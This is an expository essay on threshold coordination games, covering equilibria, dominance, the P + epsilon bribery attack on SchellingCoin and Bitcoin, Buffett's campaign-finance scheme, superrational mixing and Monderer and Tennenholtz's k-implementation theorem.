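# Conditional payments and commitments in threshold coordination games

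## Threshold games, equilibria and dominant strategies

In a threshold coordination game, each member of a group picks one of two actions, and payoffs jump when the number picking one of them reaches a set level, such as a majority. Committee votes and the adoption of technical standards can both work this way. In some of these games, an outsider can change what everyone does by promising money and end up paying nothing, because the promise covers only an outcome that the promise itself prevents. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows this for committees facing a lobbyist. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a similar attack, which Buterin credits to Andrew Miller, on blockchain systems that pay people for voting with the majority.

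The answer depends on the kind of game the group is playing, so the games come first.

### Equilibrium and dominance

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function, which gives each player a number for every combination of actions the group might choose. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) sets out the simplest form, in which each player acts without knowing what the others have done. The payoffs are meant to capture everything a player cares about, including any enjoyment of helping others. Treating payoffs as sums of money therefore assumes away altruism, envy and dislike of risk, and any argument that simply adds a promised sum to a player's payoff depends on that assumption.

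A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be better for everybody than others.

Dominance is a stronger condition than equilibrium. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. It weakly dominates if its payoff is never lower and is higher in at least one case. An action that dominates every alternative is a dominant strategy, either strictly or weakly. To play her part in an equilibrium, a player must guess correctly what the others will do, but she can choose a dominant strategy without guessing. Anyone hoping to steer a group would therefore like to give its members a dominant strategy.

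No strictly dominated action can appear in a Nash equilibrium. So if every player has a strictly dominant strategy, the game has exactly one equilibrium. A weakly dominated action can appear in an equilibrium, but only if the player is certain that the case in which it does worse won't occur.

### The 99-player majority game

A worked example comes from DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a LessWrong post that restates Buterin's scenario for game theorists. Ninety-nine players choose simultaneously, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Here "defect" means to vote for an attack on the group and implies no moral judgement. The attack succeeds if 50 or more players defect. Each player earns 10 for choosing as the majority does, and everyone loses 1 if the attack succeeds, however they voted.

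Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, analysed choices of this kind by writing each payoff as a function of how many of the *others* choose each way. This is safer than using a table with two rows, one where the attack fails and cooperators get 10 and defectors 0, and one where it succeeds and cooperators get -1 and defectors 9. Such a table treats the outcome as settled before the player moves, and in one case it isn't. Let k be the number of the other 98 players who defect.

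| Others who defect (k) | Payoff to cooperating | Payoff to defecting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 48 | 10 | 0 | Cooperate, by 10 |
| 49 | 10 | 9 | Cooperate, by 1 |
| 50 to 98 | -1 | 9 | Defect, by 10 |

In the middle row, k = 49 and the other players have split evenly. If the last player cooperates, there are 49 defectors and the attack fails. If she defects, there are 50 and it succeeds. She is a pivotal player, meaning one whose own choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. She receives the 10 for matching the majority either way, since her choice creates the majority, so the two actions differ only by the loss of 1 from a successful attack. In every other row, her choice does not affect whether the attack succeeds.

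"All cooperate" is an equilibrium because each player faces k = 0, earns 10, and would earn 0 by switching. "All defect" is also an equilibrium because each player faces k = 98, earns 9, and would earn -1 by switching. No split between the two actions is an equilibrium. A defector would gain by switching unless at least 50 others defect, which means at least 51 defectors in total, and any cooperator facing that many would gain by defecting.

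There is also an equilibrium in which everyone randomises, defecting with a probability of about 0.5005 and expecting a payoff of about 4.9. Players are unlikely to settle there. If the others became even slightly more likely to defect, every player would strictly prefer to defect. Nachbar doubts the randomised equilibrium of a simpler coordination game because it gives everyone a lower payoff than the alternatives and is unstable, and both reasons apply here.

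So neither action is dominant, because cooperating is better for k up to 49 and defecting is better from 50 on. DanielVarga expects everyone to cooperate because the loss of 1 breaks the symmetry and leaves "all cooperate" paying 10 against 9. This prediction is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the definition of equilibrium, since a player who is sure that 50 others will defect should defect too. In the version Buterin starts from, voters receive a reward P for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. Without even this small tie-breaker, only the expectation that others will vote truthfully sustains the honest outcome.

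*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses a version of the stag hunt in which N language-model agents each choose Stag or Hare, and coordination succeeds if at least M choose Stag. A Stag player gets the highest payoff when coordination succeeds and the lowest when it fails. A Hare player's payoffs lie between these and are at least as high when coordination fails as when it succeeds. The 99-player game has the same ordering, with N = 99, M = 50 and "cooperate" in place of Stag. Cooperating pays 10 if coordination succeeds and -1 if it fails, while not cooperating pays 9 if coordination fails and 0 if it succeeds.

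### The prisoner's dilemma

People often describe any situation where a group might end up in a bad outcome as a prisoner's dilemma. The 99-player game is not one. Here are the payoffs of a standard two-player prisoner's dilemma, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use them to test language models, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
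| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two players each start with 1, and cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both players with 1 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. The same reasoning applies to the general form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), where the payoff is highest for a lone defector, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a lone cooperator.

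The games differ in what a player would do if she were sure that everyone else was cooperating. Nachbar points out that, by this test, a familiar scene from police dramas is not a prisoner's dilemma. The officer tells a suspect that his partner has already confessed, so he had better confess too. This usually implies that silence would have been best if the partner had kept quiet, in which case both staying silent is an equilibrium and the game is closer to the 99-player one. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, describe the same distinction in terms of greed, the incentive to defect when the other player cooperates, and fear, the disincentive to cooperate when the other defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while the stag hunt and the 99-player game have only fear.

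Schelling distinguished two kinds of situation. In some, the better set of choices is self-enforcing once people confidently expect it, and the only problem is that a group can get stuck at the worse one. In others, including the prisoner's dilemma, the better set of choices requires coercion, an enforceable contract, or a way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested how much this matters to real people. Groups of five voted on which of two games to play, and then each member repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a shared project. One game was a prisoner's dilemma and the other a "tipping" game with two stable equilibria, everybody contributing or nobody. In one treatment the payoffs were these:

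| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute (either game) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Hold back, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Hold back, tipping game | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Contributors earn the same in both games. The only difference is that in the tipping game a player who holds back gets no benefit from other people's contributions, which makes contributing the better choice once two others do it. Every group that chose the tipping game reached and sustained full contribution, including in a second treatment where full contribution paid 8 each instead of 10. These results call for some caution because the votes were public. Members of a group that had just chosen the tipping game had good reason to think most of the group meant to contribute, and five people who can watch one another vote can coordinate much more easily than 99 strangers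 who can't see what the others choose.

### Threshold public goods

A third kind of game also has a threshold and is easy to confuse with the first. In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984), each person either makes a fixed contribution or doesn't, and the group gets the good only if enough people contribute. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) uses a version without refunds. Everyone receives a benefit of 1 if at least t of the n players contribute, and each contributor pays a cost c, between 0 and 1, whether or not the project succeeds.

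Let n = 99 and t = 50, to match the majority game. A player is pivotal when exactly 49 others contribute, and then she should contribute, since she gets 1 - c instead of 0. If 50 or more others contribute, she gets the good anyway and is better off keeping her money. As before, it is an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, but it is not one for everybody to contribute, because each of the 99 could save c by dropping out. If nobody randomises, the equilibria that provide the good have exactly 50 contributors and 49 free riders, and there are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to choose the 50.

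If the players have no way to sort themselves into contributors and free riders, and all contribute with the same probability, contributing makes sense only when the chance of being pivotal is at least c. With 98 others and a threshold of 50, that chance peaks at about 0.08, when each of the others contributes half the time. If the cost is more than about 8% of the benefit, the only equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike is therefore the one where nobody contributes. Full contribution is an equilibrium only when the threshold equals the size of the group, because nobody can then free ride without making the project fail.

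### What an outsider can promise

A sponsor is an outside party who promises payments to the players but does not play, and may be an attacker or a benefactor. An action-only payment depends only on the recipient's own action, such as 5 to anyone who votes yes. A conditional payment also depends on what the others do or on the group's outcome, such as 5 to anyone who votes yes if the motion fails. Escrow is money that the sponsor locks up with a third party or in a program, which releases it only if stated conditions are met.

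Something like escrow is needed because there is reason to doubt a promise to pay out a large sum if one's plan fails. This is an old problem with threats. Nachbar gives the case of a monopolist who threatens a price war against any new entrant. If the entrant believes the threat and stays away, the monopolist never has to fight, and the two are in equilibrium. But the monopolist would get -1 from fighting and 15 from giving way, so a clear-headed entrant has no reason to believe the threat.

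Suppose, though, that the players do believe the sponsor. In the 99-player game, a sponsor who wants everyone to defect has to move the group away from "all cooperate", and a payment to defectors that is due only if the attack fails is meant to do this. Once everyone defects, each player earns 9 and would get -1 by switching back to cooperating alone, so the sponsor doesn't have to do anything more to maintain the new outcome.

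In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because each player earns 2 and could earn 3 by defecting. A sponsor cannot close this gap of 1 by promising payments only in the other three outcomes, since those promises can only add to what a defector receives. To keep both players cooperating, the sponsor must promise each of them at least 1 for mutual cooperation, and must actually pay it when they cooperate.

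A threshold public good is an intermediate case. A group with exactly the 50 contributors it needs will stay at 50 without help, but a sponsor who wants all 99 people to contribute would have to keep paying those whose money the project doesn't need. Refund bonuses, which are paid to pledgers only if a project misses its target, are one way to try to get such a group up to its threshold.

The limit on the prisoner's dilemma applies to a sponsor who can pay players but not fine them. A penalty for defecting can sustain mutual cooperation without anyone ever paying it. Barrett and Dannenberg describe an earlier experiment, by Pedro Dal Bó and two colleagues, in which players could vote to fine anyone who defected on a cooperating partner. The fine made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but only about half the groups voted for it.

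## A payment promised only if the attack fails

In the 99-player game, everyone cooperates because each player expects the others to. A sponsor of the attack therefore has to make defecting worthwhile for players who still expect the attack to fail. In January 2015 Andrew Miller thought of a promise that does this and costs the sponsor nothing if the attack succeeds. Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published it later that month as the "P + epsilon attack".

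### The attack on SchellingCoin

Miller's target was SchellingCoin, a scheme that Buterin had proposed for getting strangers to report facts. Programs that run on a blockchain sometimes depend on facts about the outside world, such as whether it rained in Paris this morning, and no trusted official supplies them. In the version that Lesaege, George and Ast describe in *Kleros* (2021), every coin holder votes yes or no by secret ballot. Holders who vote with the majority gain 10% of their coins and the rest lose 10%, without anyone checking whether the majority's answer is true.

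The scheme relies on Schelling's observation that people who can't communicate often settle on the same answer because it stands out. If they have to meet a stranger in New York without arranging a time or place, most choose noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Buterin expected the truth to stand out in the same way, so that each voter would report it only because she expected the others to.

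Buterin simplifies the scheme so that a voter gets a reward P for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. The true answer is 0, and the attacker wants the vote to come out as 1. The attacker promises to pay P + ε, where ε is small, to everyone who votes 1, but only if the attack fails and the majority votes 0.

| | You vote 0 | You vote 1, no promise | You vote 1, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
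| **Majority votes 0** | P | 0 | P + ε |
| **Majority votes 1** | 0 | P | P |

Without the promise, a voter does best by voting as she expects the majority to vote. With it, she does better by voting 1 whatever the majority does. If the attack fails, she gets P + ε instead of P, and if it succeeds, she gets P instead of nothing. Every voter can work this out, so they all vote 1, and the attacker never has to pay.

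The attacker's money changes only one of the four outcomes. Once the majority is voting 1, SchellingCoin itself pays people for voting 1 and penalises anyone who still votes truthfully.

Buterin contrasts this with Nicolas Houy's earlier argument that an attacker could take over certain blockchains for free. Unlike Miller's attacker, Houy's has to convince people that the attack will succeed. Miller's attacker insures voters against failure, so a voter who is sure the attack will fail has just as much reason to join it. Voters do have to believe that the attacker will pay, and Buterin lists three ways to make the promise credible: an Ethereum contract that pays out automatically, a trusted escrow provider, or the attacker's own reputation.

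### The same promise to Bitcoin miners

Buterin then applied the idea to proof of work, the system that secures Bitcoin. Miners use computing power to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger, and in early 2015 each block earned its miner 25 bitcoin. Sometimes the ledger splits into two competing versions, or forks. A miner keeps the 25 bitcoin only if the fork they worked on prevails, so mining is also a game of matching the majority.

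Suppose an attacker has paid for goods on the main fork, A, and wants to cancel those payments by getting everyone to adopt a second fork, B, where he never made them. He promises 25.01 bitcoin to everyone who mines on B if B loses.

| | You mine on A | You mine on B, no promise | You mine on B, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Others mine on A** | 25 | 0 | 25.01 |
| **Others mine on B** | 0 | 25 | 25 |

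The attacker has to cheat many people at once, or bet on a fall in the price of bitcoin, so that no single victim has a strong motive to fight back. The amount he must promise depends on the block reward and the length of the fork, not on the price of half the world's mining equipment. Buterin concluded that proof of work has "virtually no cryptoeconomic security margin at all".

He also acknowledged that proof of work had survived, and suggested that enough miners might be altruistic to leave attackers unsure of success. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024), a survey, still classes the P + epsilon attack as theoretical. Designers of voting systems have nonetheless prepared for it. Kleros, designed by Lesaege, George and Ast, pays juries of strangers to settle disputes and rewards jurors for agreeing with the final ruling. Under the policy of its highest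 court, jurors hearing an appeal should look for signs of P + epsilon attacks as well as ordinary bribes.

### Buffett's eccentric billionaire

DanielVarga reports that a reader of Buterin's post recognised the scheme as one the investor Warren Buffett had already proposed. Buffett described it in the New York Times in 2000 as a way to get Congress to pass a campaign finance bill that its members had good reason to dislike. The bill would have raised the limit on an individual's contribution from $1,000 to $5,000 and banned all other contributions, including those from corporations.

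Bangor Daily News' *Congress vs. the billionaire* quotes the central passage, in which an "eccentric billionaire" announces that if the bill is defeated, he will give $1 billion to whichever party delivered the most votes for it. Each party supports the bill to keep the other from collecting the money, so the bill passes and the billionaire pays nothing.

The newspaper was not convinced, because it expected the leaders of both parties in the Senate to keep the bill from coming to a vote. This is a gap in the promise, since it depends on how votes divide when a bill is defeated and so gives nobody a reason to hold the vote. SchellingCoin voters can't shelve the question. The newspaper's one consolation for the billionaire was that if the bill stayed stuck in a subcommittee, the public would learn that the existing system was worth more than $1 billion to Congress.

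The scheme has another weakness even if the bill reaches the floor. *Game Theory As A Dark Art* presents a nearly identical scheme, taken from *The Art of Strategy*, in which a plutocrat wants Congress to pass a bill that voters hate. A commenter objected that unanimous support is not a Nash equilibrium. A member who expects all the others to vote for the bill can vote against it to please her constituents, since it will pass anyway and no money will change hands. The post's author accepted this and suggested that each party's whips would instead make about 51% of their members vote in favour.

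Buffett's promise can push the parties up to the threshold, but only party discipline holds an individual member there, because Congress doesn't pay its members for being on the winning side. The P + epsilon attack is more dangerous because, under SchellingCoin's own rules, a voter who breaks with a majority of 1s, the result the attacker wants, loses P.

### The promise in the 99-player game

DanielVarga's game is SchellingCoin with 99 voters, a reward of 10 and one addition: everybody loses 1 if the attack succeeds. The sponsor promises 11 to each defector if the attack fails. DanielVarga sets out the new payoffs in two rows:

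| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails** | 10 | 11 |
| **Attack succeeds** | -1 | 9 |

Defecting is better in both rows, and DanielVarga's post accordingly calls it a dominant strategy. But the two rows again leave out the pivotal case. It appears in the full table, where k is the number of other players who defect:

| Others who defect (k) | Payoff to cooperating | Payoff to defecting | Better action |
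|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 48 | 10 | 11 | Defect, by 1 |
| 49 | 10 | 9 | Cooperate, by 1 |
| 50 to 98 | -1 | 9 | Defect, by 10 |

The promise changes only the top row, where defecting used to pay 0. In the middle row, where the player is pivotal, cooperating is still better by 1. If she defects, the attack succeeds and the sponsor owes her nothing, so the size of the promise makes no difference. The sponsor can make defecting better in this case only by also promising a payment if the attack succeeds.

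So defecting is not even a weakly dominant strategy. A commenter called Woett also saw this, reasoning that if defecting were dominant, there should be only one equilibrium, yet he could find a second. Suppose 50 players cooperate and 49 defect. Each cooperator faces k = 49, earns 10 and would get 9 by switching. Each defector faces k = 48, earns 11 and would get 10 by switching. No player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

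Any set of 49 defectors gives an equilibrium if everyone else cooperates. The only other equilibrium in which nobody randomises is "all defect", which was also an equilibrium without the promise and still pays each player 9. With any other number of defectors, at least one cooperator would gain by defecting. "All cooperate" is no longer an equilibrium, since any player could earn 11 instead of 10 by defecting alone.

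Every player prefers the 50/49 split to "all defect", but it is the worst possible outcome for the sponsor, because the attack fails by a single vote and he owes 49 × 11 = 539. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* observes more generally that an attacker who narrowly fails may have to pay almost half of the voters.

DanielVarga conceded the point in his reply to Woett. He said the "sleight of hand" was Buterin's claim that joining the attack is best whatever a voter believes. A voter who believes that the others have split 49 to 49 should not join, but the two-row table omits that case.

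Buterin's claim is more accurate for the game he was describing, in which voters don't care whether the attack succeeds. If the 98 other voters split evenly, a voter's own choice decides the majority, so she gets P and the attacker pays her nothing whichever way she votes. Voting 1 is better in every other case, so it is weakly dominant.

A 50/49 split is also an equilibrium in Buterin's game, but a less stable one. The 50 truthful voters stay only because they would gain nothing by switching, and the slightest doubt about the count would lead them to switch. In DanielVarga's game, the loss of 1 gives them a positive reason to stay. Dominance fails there only because the players have a stake in the outcome.

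### The chance of casting the decisive vote

Buterin replied in the comments on DanielVarga's post that he had not overlooked the pivotal case. He divides people's reasons for behaving well into payments from the system, altruism, and a personal stake in the system's survival. The first two apply however other people vote. The third matters to a voter's decision only in proportion to the chance that her vote decides the outcome.

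He did not think a split as exact as 50 to 49 could persist in a large group of real people, some of whom would be confused, late or irrational. He preferred to start with a probability distribution over how many players will choose each action and use it to calculate how likely one vote is to matter.

The numbers support his claim that the split is fragile. Suppose the players have somehow agreed on which 49 will defect, but each has a small chance of doing the opposite of what she agreed. A cooperator gains 1 by cooperating if exactly 49 others defect, loses 1 if fewer do, and loses 10 if more do. Fewer and more are equally likely, so she should cooperate only if she is at least 85% sure that exactly 49 others will defect. Her confidence falls below that level once each player's chance of breaking the agreement exceeds about 1 in 560.

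In DanielVarga's game, players are identical, choose simultaneously and can't communicate, so they can't agree on roles. If everyone defects with the same probability, a player's chance of being pivotal is at most about 8%, as in the threshold public good. Defecting loses her 1 if she is pivotal and gains her at least 1 otherwise, so on average she gains at least 0.92 - 0.08 = 0.84, whatever probability the others use. "All defect" is therefore the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy.

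This argument extends to players who don't expect the others to behave alike. Defecting is the best choice for anyone who thinks the chance of an exact 49 to 49 split among the others is less than one half. This is weaker than dominance, which requires defecting to be best whatever the others do, but it's hard to see how a player without inside information could put the chance at one half or more.

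The result also holds if a successful attack costs each player 40 instead of 1. Each player now has more to lose from casting the decisive vote, but the chance of doing so is still so small that "all defect" remains the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. The sponsor still pays nothing, and each player ends up with -30 instead of the 10 she would have received if everyone had cooperated. Other equilibria of this kind appear only when the loss exceeds about 44.

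A small committee is much better protected. If there are three players and two must defect for the attack to succeed, a player's chance of being pivotal can be as high as one half. With the other payoffs and the promise unchanged, the critical loss drops from about 44 to √10, or about 3.2. If the loss is 4, for instance, there is an equilibrium in which each player defects only about 13% of the time.

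Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, develops the same point for Bitcoin, where a successful attack might destroy the currency and with it the miners' future income. Eric Budish had calculated the cost of bribing the miners by assuming that each must be compensated for that whole loss. Newman argues that a miner needs compensation only for the part of the loss that her own participation causes. If she stands to lose U when the attack succeeds, gives up u in rewards while taking part, and thinks joining raises the chance of success by at most ε, then taking part costs her at most u + εU.

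Adding this up over all the miners gives the attacker's bill. Let T be the number of blocks the attack lasts, R the reward for each block, and v the future income the miners would lose, measured in block rewards. Budish's figure is (T + v)R. Newman's is (T + fv)R, where f is the highest probability that any bribed miner assigns to her participation being decisive. Newman takes v to be 200,000, a little under four years of mining, which puts Budish's figure at more than 1.2 million bitcoin. If f is 1%, the part of the bill that covers future income is only about 12,500 bitcoin.

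Newman expects f to be roughly a miner's share of total computing power, so the attack becomes cheaper as the system spreads that power more widely. If the attacker can persuade everyone that the attack is bound to succeed, f falls to zero. Newman's attacker does pay the miners who join, so this is not a P + epsilon attack. As in Miller's attack, each participant ignores most of the damage because nearly all of it would happen without her.

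Buterin goes further than Newman and sets the chance of being pivotal to zero, as if there were infinitely many voters of negligible size. He wants to guarantee that any attacker must spend at least some fixed fraction of the capital that all the network's participants have invested. Nobody can prove that a voter's chance of being pivotal will stay above any particular level, so he doesn't let the designer rely on it. He also assumes that hostile participants collude perfectly. He accepts that this is a double standard, but it is a sensible one for someone building a secure system.

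For a particular game, though, zero is an approximation. It works well for 99 players with a small stake but badly for a committee of three. It also leaves out the 50/49 equilibria, which matters if the players can coordinate on one of them.

### The superrational reply

DanielVarga instead concluded from the exchange that dominance was a flawed concept and that sensible players would see through the ruse. They would realise that everyone else was going through the same analysis and choose the policy that is best if everyone adopts it. Players who reason like this are called superrational.

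The players earn 10 each if they all cooperate and 9 each if they all defect. They can do better than either by taking some of the sponsor's money. Another commenter, FeepingCreature, suggested that everyone defect with a probability of 0.49, so that the attack would probably fail and about half of the players would collect the promised payment. Buterin agreed that the superrational probability approaches one half. His own post mentions a similar plan, and Lesaege and colleagues cite it as a known response to the attack.

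For 99 players, 0.49 is much too high. The expected number of defectors is then 48.5, and chance alone pushes it to 50 or more about 42% of the time. These are the expected payoffs when everyone uses the same probability:

| Probability of defecting | Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.36 | 0.2% | 10.35 |
| 0.49 | 42% | 7.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 9 |

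The best probability of defecting is about 0.36, which usually produces about 36 defectors, well short of 50. A probability of 0.49 is worse than giving in to the attack outright. Woett and FeepingCreature were right that the best probability rises towards one half as the group grows, because the share of players who defect then varies less from its average. But even with 9,999 players, the best probability is only about 0.48.

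The gain over plain cooperation is only 0.35 per player, although the sponsor can expect to pay out about 390 in total. Most of that money just replaces the reward of 10 that each defector gives up by voting with the minority, and the group comes out ahead by only 1 per defector.

Buterin notes that mixing works better when the system divides a fixed total among the majority instead of paying each of them a fixed amount. Suppose the 99 players' rewards come from a pot of 990, shared equally among those who match the majority. Each defector now leaves more for the cooperators. If the sponsor still promises 11, there is a stable equilibrium in which everyone defects with probability 1/11. In a typical round, nine players defect, the other 90 get 11 each from the pot, and the attack fails. If a few more players defected, cooperating would pay more than 11, so some would switch back. Lesaege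 and colleagues describe a related "lone voice of reason" effect in Kleros, where jurors divide their rewards within each round of voting, and they credit it with making these attacks less viable.

But the sponsor can respond by promising more. When 48 others defect, a player who cooperates is one of 51 sharing the pot and gets about 19.4. A promise of 20 therefore makes defecting better whenever the attack fails regardless of her vote, and the situation is again like the original game. Buterin makes this objection in general terms, arguing that players will abandon any mixture if the promise is high enough.

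With fixed rewards, the promise of 11 is already enough to tempt every player to defect. Suppose everyone else defects with a probability of 0.36. A player who does the same expects 10.35, while one who defects with certainty expects 10.99, because her single vote hardly affects the chance that the attack succeeds. Her expected payoff rises linearly with her own probability of defecting, so if 0.37 is better for her than 0.36, then 1 is better still. Every player has the same incentive, and if they all defect, the attack succeeds and they get 9 each.

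Mixing at 0.36 is thus not an equilibrium, so the superrational reply needs a reason why a player cannot change her own policy while the others keep theirs. One possible reason is that the players are copies of one another. If 99 copies of a program face the same decision, a copy that decides to defect outright can infer that all the others have too, so its choice is between 10.35 and 9. The copies must still draw their random numbers independently, because otherwise they would all cooperate or all defect and could never earn more than 10.

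DanielVarga accepted that superrationality works best when players know they are clones or copies of the same software, which is rare in real life. He thought resisting the P + epsilon attack required less than this, because the ruse is so easy to see through. But a player who understands that everyone would be better off cooperating can still notice that she gets 11 by defecting while the others cooperate.

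A bloc of at least 50 copies can defeat the attack even if all the other players defect. If the bloc has exactly 50 members and the other 49 players defect, every member must cooperate for certain. Each member would then earn 10, and each player outside the bloc would get 11. With 49 copies or fewer, the outsiders can make the attack succeed by themselves, so the copies may as well join them.

A binding agreement can replace similarity, but an agreement to randomise is hard to enforce. Others can at best see how a player voted, not the probability she used, so a player who defects on purpose can claim it was chance. Drawing lots in public and naming the defectors would be simpler. If 49 defectors are drawn, the average payoff is about 10.49, which is higher than mixing can achieve. In principle this needs no contract, since it is one of Woett's equilibria, but a single extra defector would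 change the result of the vote.

If the players draw only 40 names, the average remains 10.40 and the plan still works if up to nine more players defect. But each of the 59 cooperators could then gain 1 by defecting, so this safer version needs a contract with a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it.

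## What it costs to make an action dominant

The P + epsilon promise costs its sponsor nothing when it works. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) worked out in general when a sponsor can expect to pay nothing, and how much he must pay otherwise.

The sponsor in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model can only promise each player a payment, of zero or more, for every combination of choices the group might make. He can't change the rules of the game, forbid an action, fine anyone or make anyone pay him. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that he can observe which action each player chose and that the players believe he will pay what he promised. Their only assumption about how the players choose is that nobody uses a dominated action.

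The sponsor *implements* an outcome if his promises make each player's part in that outcome her only undominated action. The k in the paper's title is a limit on the total he has to pay when that outcome occurs. Promises for other outcomes don't count towards the limit, however large they are.

### Two players and two machines

Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate the idea with two players who each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. A player who has a machine to herself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same machine, each gets half as much. Player 1's payoff comes first:

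| | Player 2: fast | Player 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Player 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

There are two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and in both the players use different machines. The trouble is that neither player knows which equilibrium the other has in mind, so they may collide. Suppose the sponsor wants player 1 on the fast machine and player 2 on the slow one. He promises 10 to player 1 if both use the fast machine, and 10 to player 2 if both use the slow one:

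| | Player 2: fast | Player 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Player 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Player 1 now does better on the fast machine whatever player 2 does, getting 13 instead of 4 or 6 instead of 2. Player 2 does better on the slow machine, getting 4 instead of 3 or 12 instead of 6. They therefore use different machines, and the sponsor pays nothing.

The sponsor's promises are larger than they need to be. Player 1 needs a promise of only 1 when both use the fast machine, because switching would give her 4 instead of 3. Player 2 needs 4 when both use the slow machine, because switching would give her 6 instead of 2. The excess is a risk to the sponsor if the players can collude. They could both use the fast machine, collect a total of 16 instead of the 10 they would get under the sponsor's plan, and split the difference. With promises of 1 and 4,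 the most they could collect by using the same machine is 8. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention collusion as a problem for later work, and their results assume that players choose separately.

### The theorem

Let z be the outcome the sponsor wants, that is, a list with one action for each of the n players. Theorem 1 of *K-Implementation* gives the price of z, meaning the smallest total that the sponsor must actually pay to implement it:

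k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

- zᵢ is player i's part in the target outcome, and z₋ᵢ stands for the parts of all the other players.
- xᵢ is any action open to player i, including zᵢ itself.
- Uᵢ is player i's payoff before the sponsor promises anything.
- The maximum is over all of player i's actions, and the sum is over all n players.

Each term is the most that one player could gain by deviating from z while everyone else follows it. The price is the sum of these gains. No term is negative, because a player can always stay with zᵢ and gain nothing. The theorem covers games in which every player has a finite number of actions and at least two.

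In such a game, zᵢ is player i's only undominated action exactly when it dominates all her other actions, so the sponsor must make zᵢ dominant for every player. Let Vᵢ be the payment he promises player i, which may depend on everyone's choices. The proof has four steps.

1. Promising player i money for any action other than zᵢ only makes zᵢ less attractive by comparison. The sponsor can set all those promises to zero.
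2. For zᵢ to be dominant, it must pay at least as much as every other action against every combination x₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. The promise for zᵢ must therefore fill any gap: Vᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ)].
3. One of these combinations is z₋ᵢ, where the others all play their parts. The gap there is player i's term in the formula. Since this is the case that will occur, the sponsor really has to pay that amount, and the price can't be lower than the sum of these terms.
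4. In every other combination, at least one of the other players has departed from z. None of these cases will occur, so the sponsor can fill the gaps in them for free. Dominance also requires zᵢ to be strictly better in at least one case, and he can arrange this by promising a little extra in one that won't occur. He therefore needs to pay no more than the sum in step 3.

The last formula in the published proof has z₋ᵢ where step 4 needs x₋ᵢ, but this slip doesn't affect the theorem. Step 4 also needs at least two players. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) states this condition explicitly. If there is only one player, nobody else can depart from z, so the sponsor has to actually pay to break any tie.

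The price is zero exactly when every term is zero, which means that no player can gain by deviating alone from z. So a sponsor can implement z at zero cost if and only if z is already a Nash equilibrium.

Dominance is much stronger than equilibrium but costs the sponsor nothing extra. Even to make z an equilibrium, he would have to pay each player her gain from deviating alone, and these payments make up the full price in Theorem 1. Dominance requires only further promises that never fall due, although players must believe them and an escrow may have to cover them.

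A price of zero guarantees only weak dominance. If a player is indifferent between zᵢ and another action when everyone else plays their part of z, the sponsor has to pay a small amount to make zᵢ strictly better. If z is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse, the sponsor can make each zᵢ strictly dominant at no cost.

### The prices of some familiar outcomes

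The formula gives the price of any outcome in the games described so far. In the threshold public good, c is again the cost of contributing.

| Game | Target outcome | Most a player gains by deviating alone | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99-player majority game | All defect | 0 | 0 |
| 99-player majority game | All cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| 99-player majority game | 50 cooperate, 49 defect | 10 for each defector, 0 for each cooperator | 490 |
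| Two-player prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping game | All five contribute | 0 | 0 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg's prisoner's dilemma | All five contribute | 3 | 15 |
| Threshold public good, 50 of 99 needed | A particular 50 contribute | 0 | 0 |
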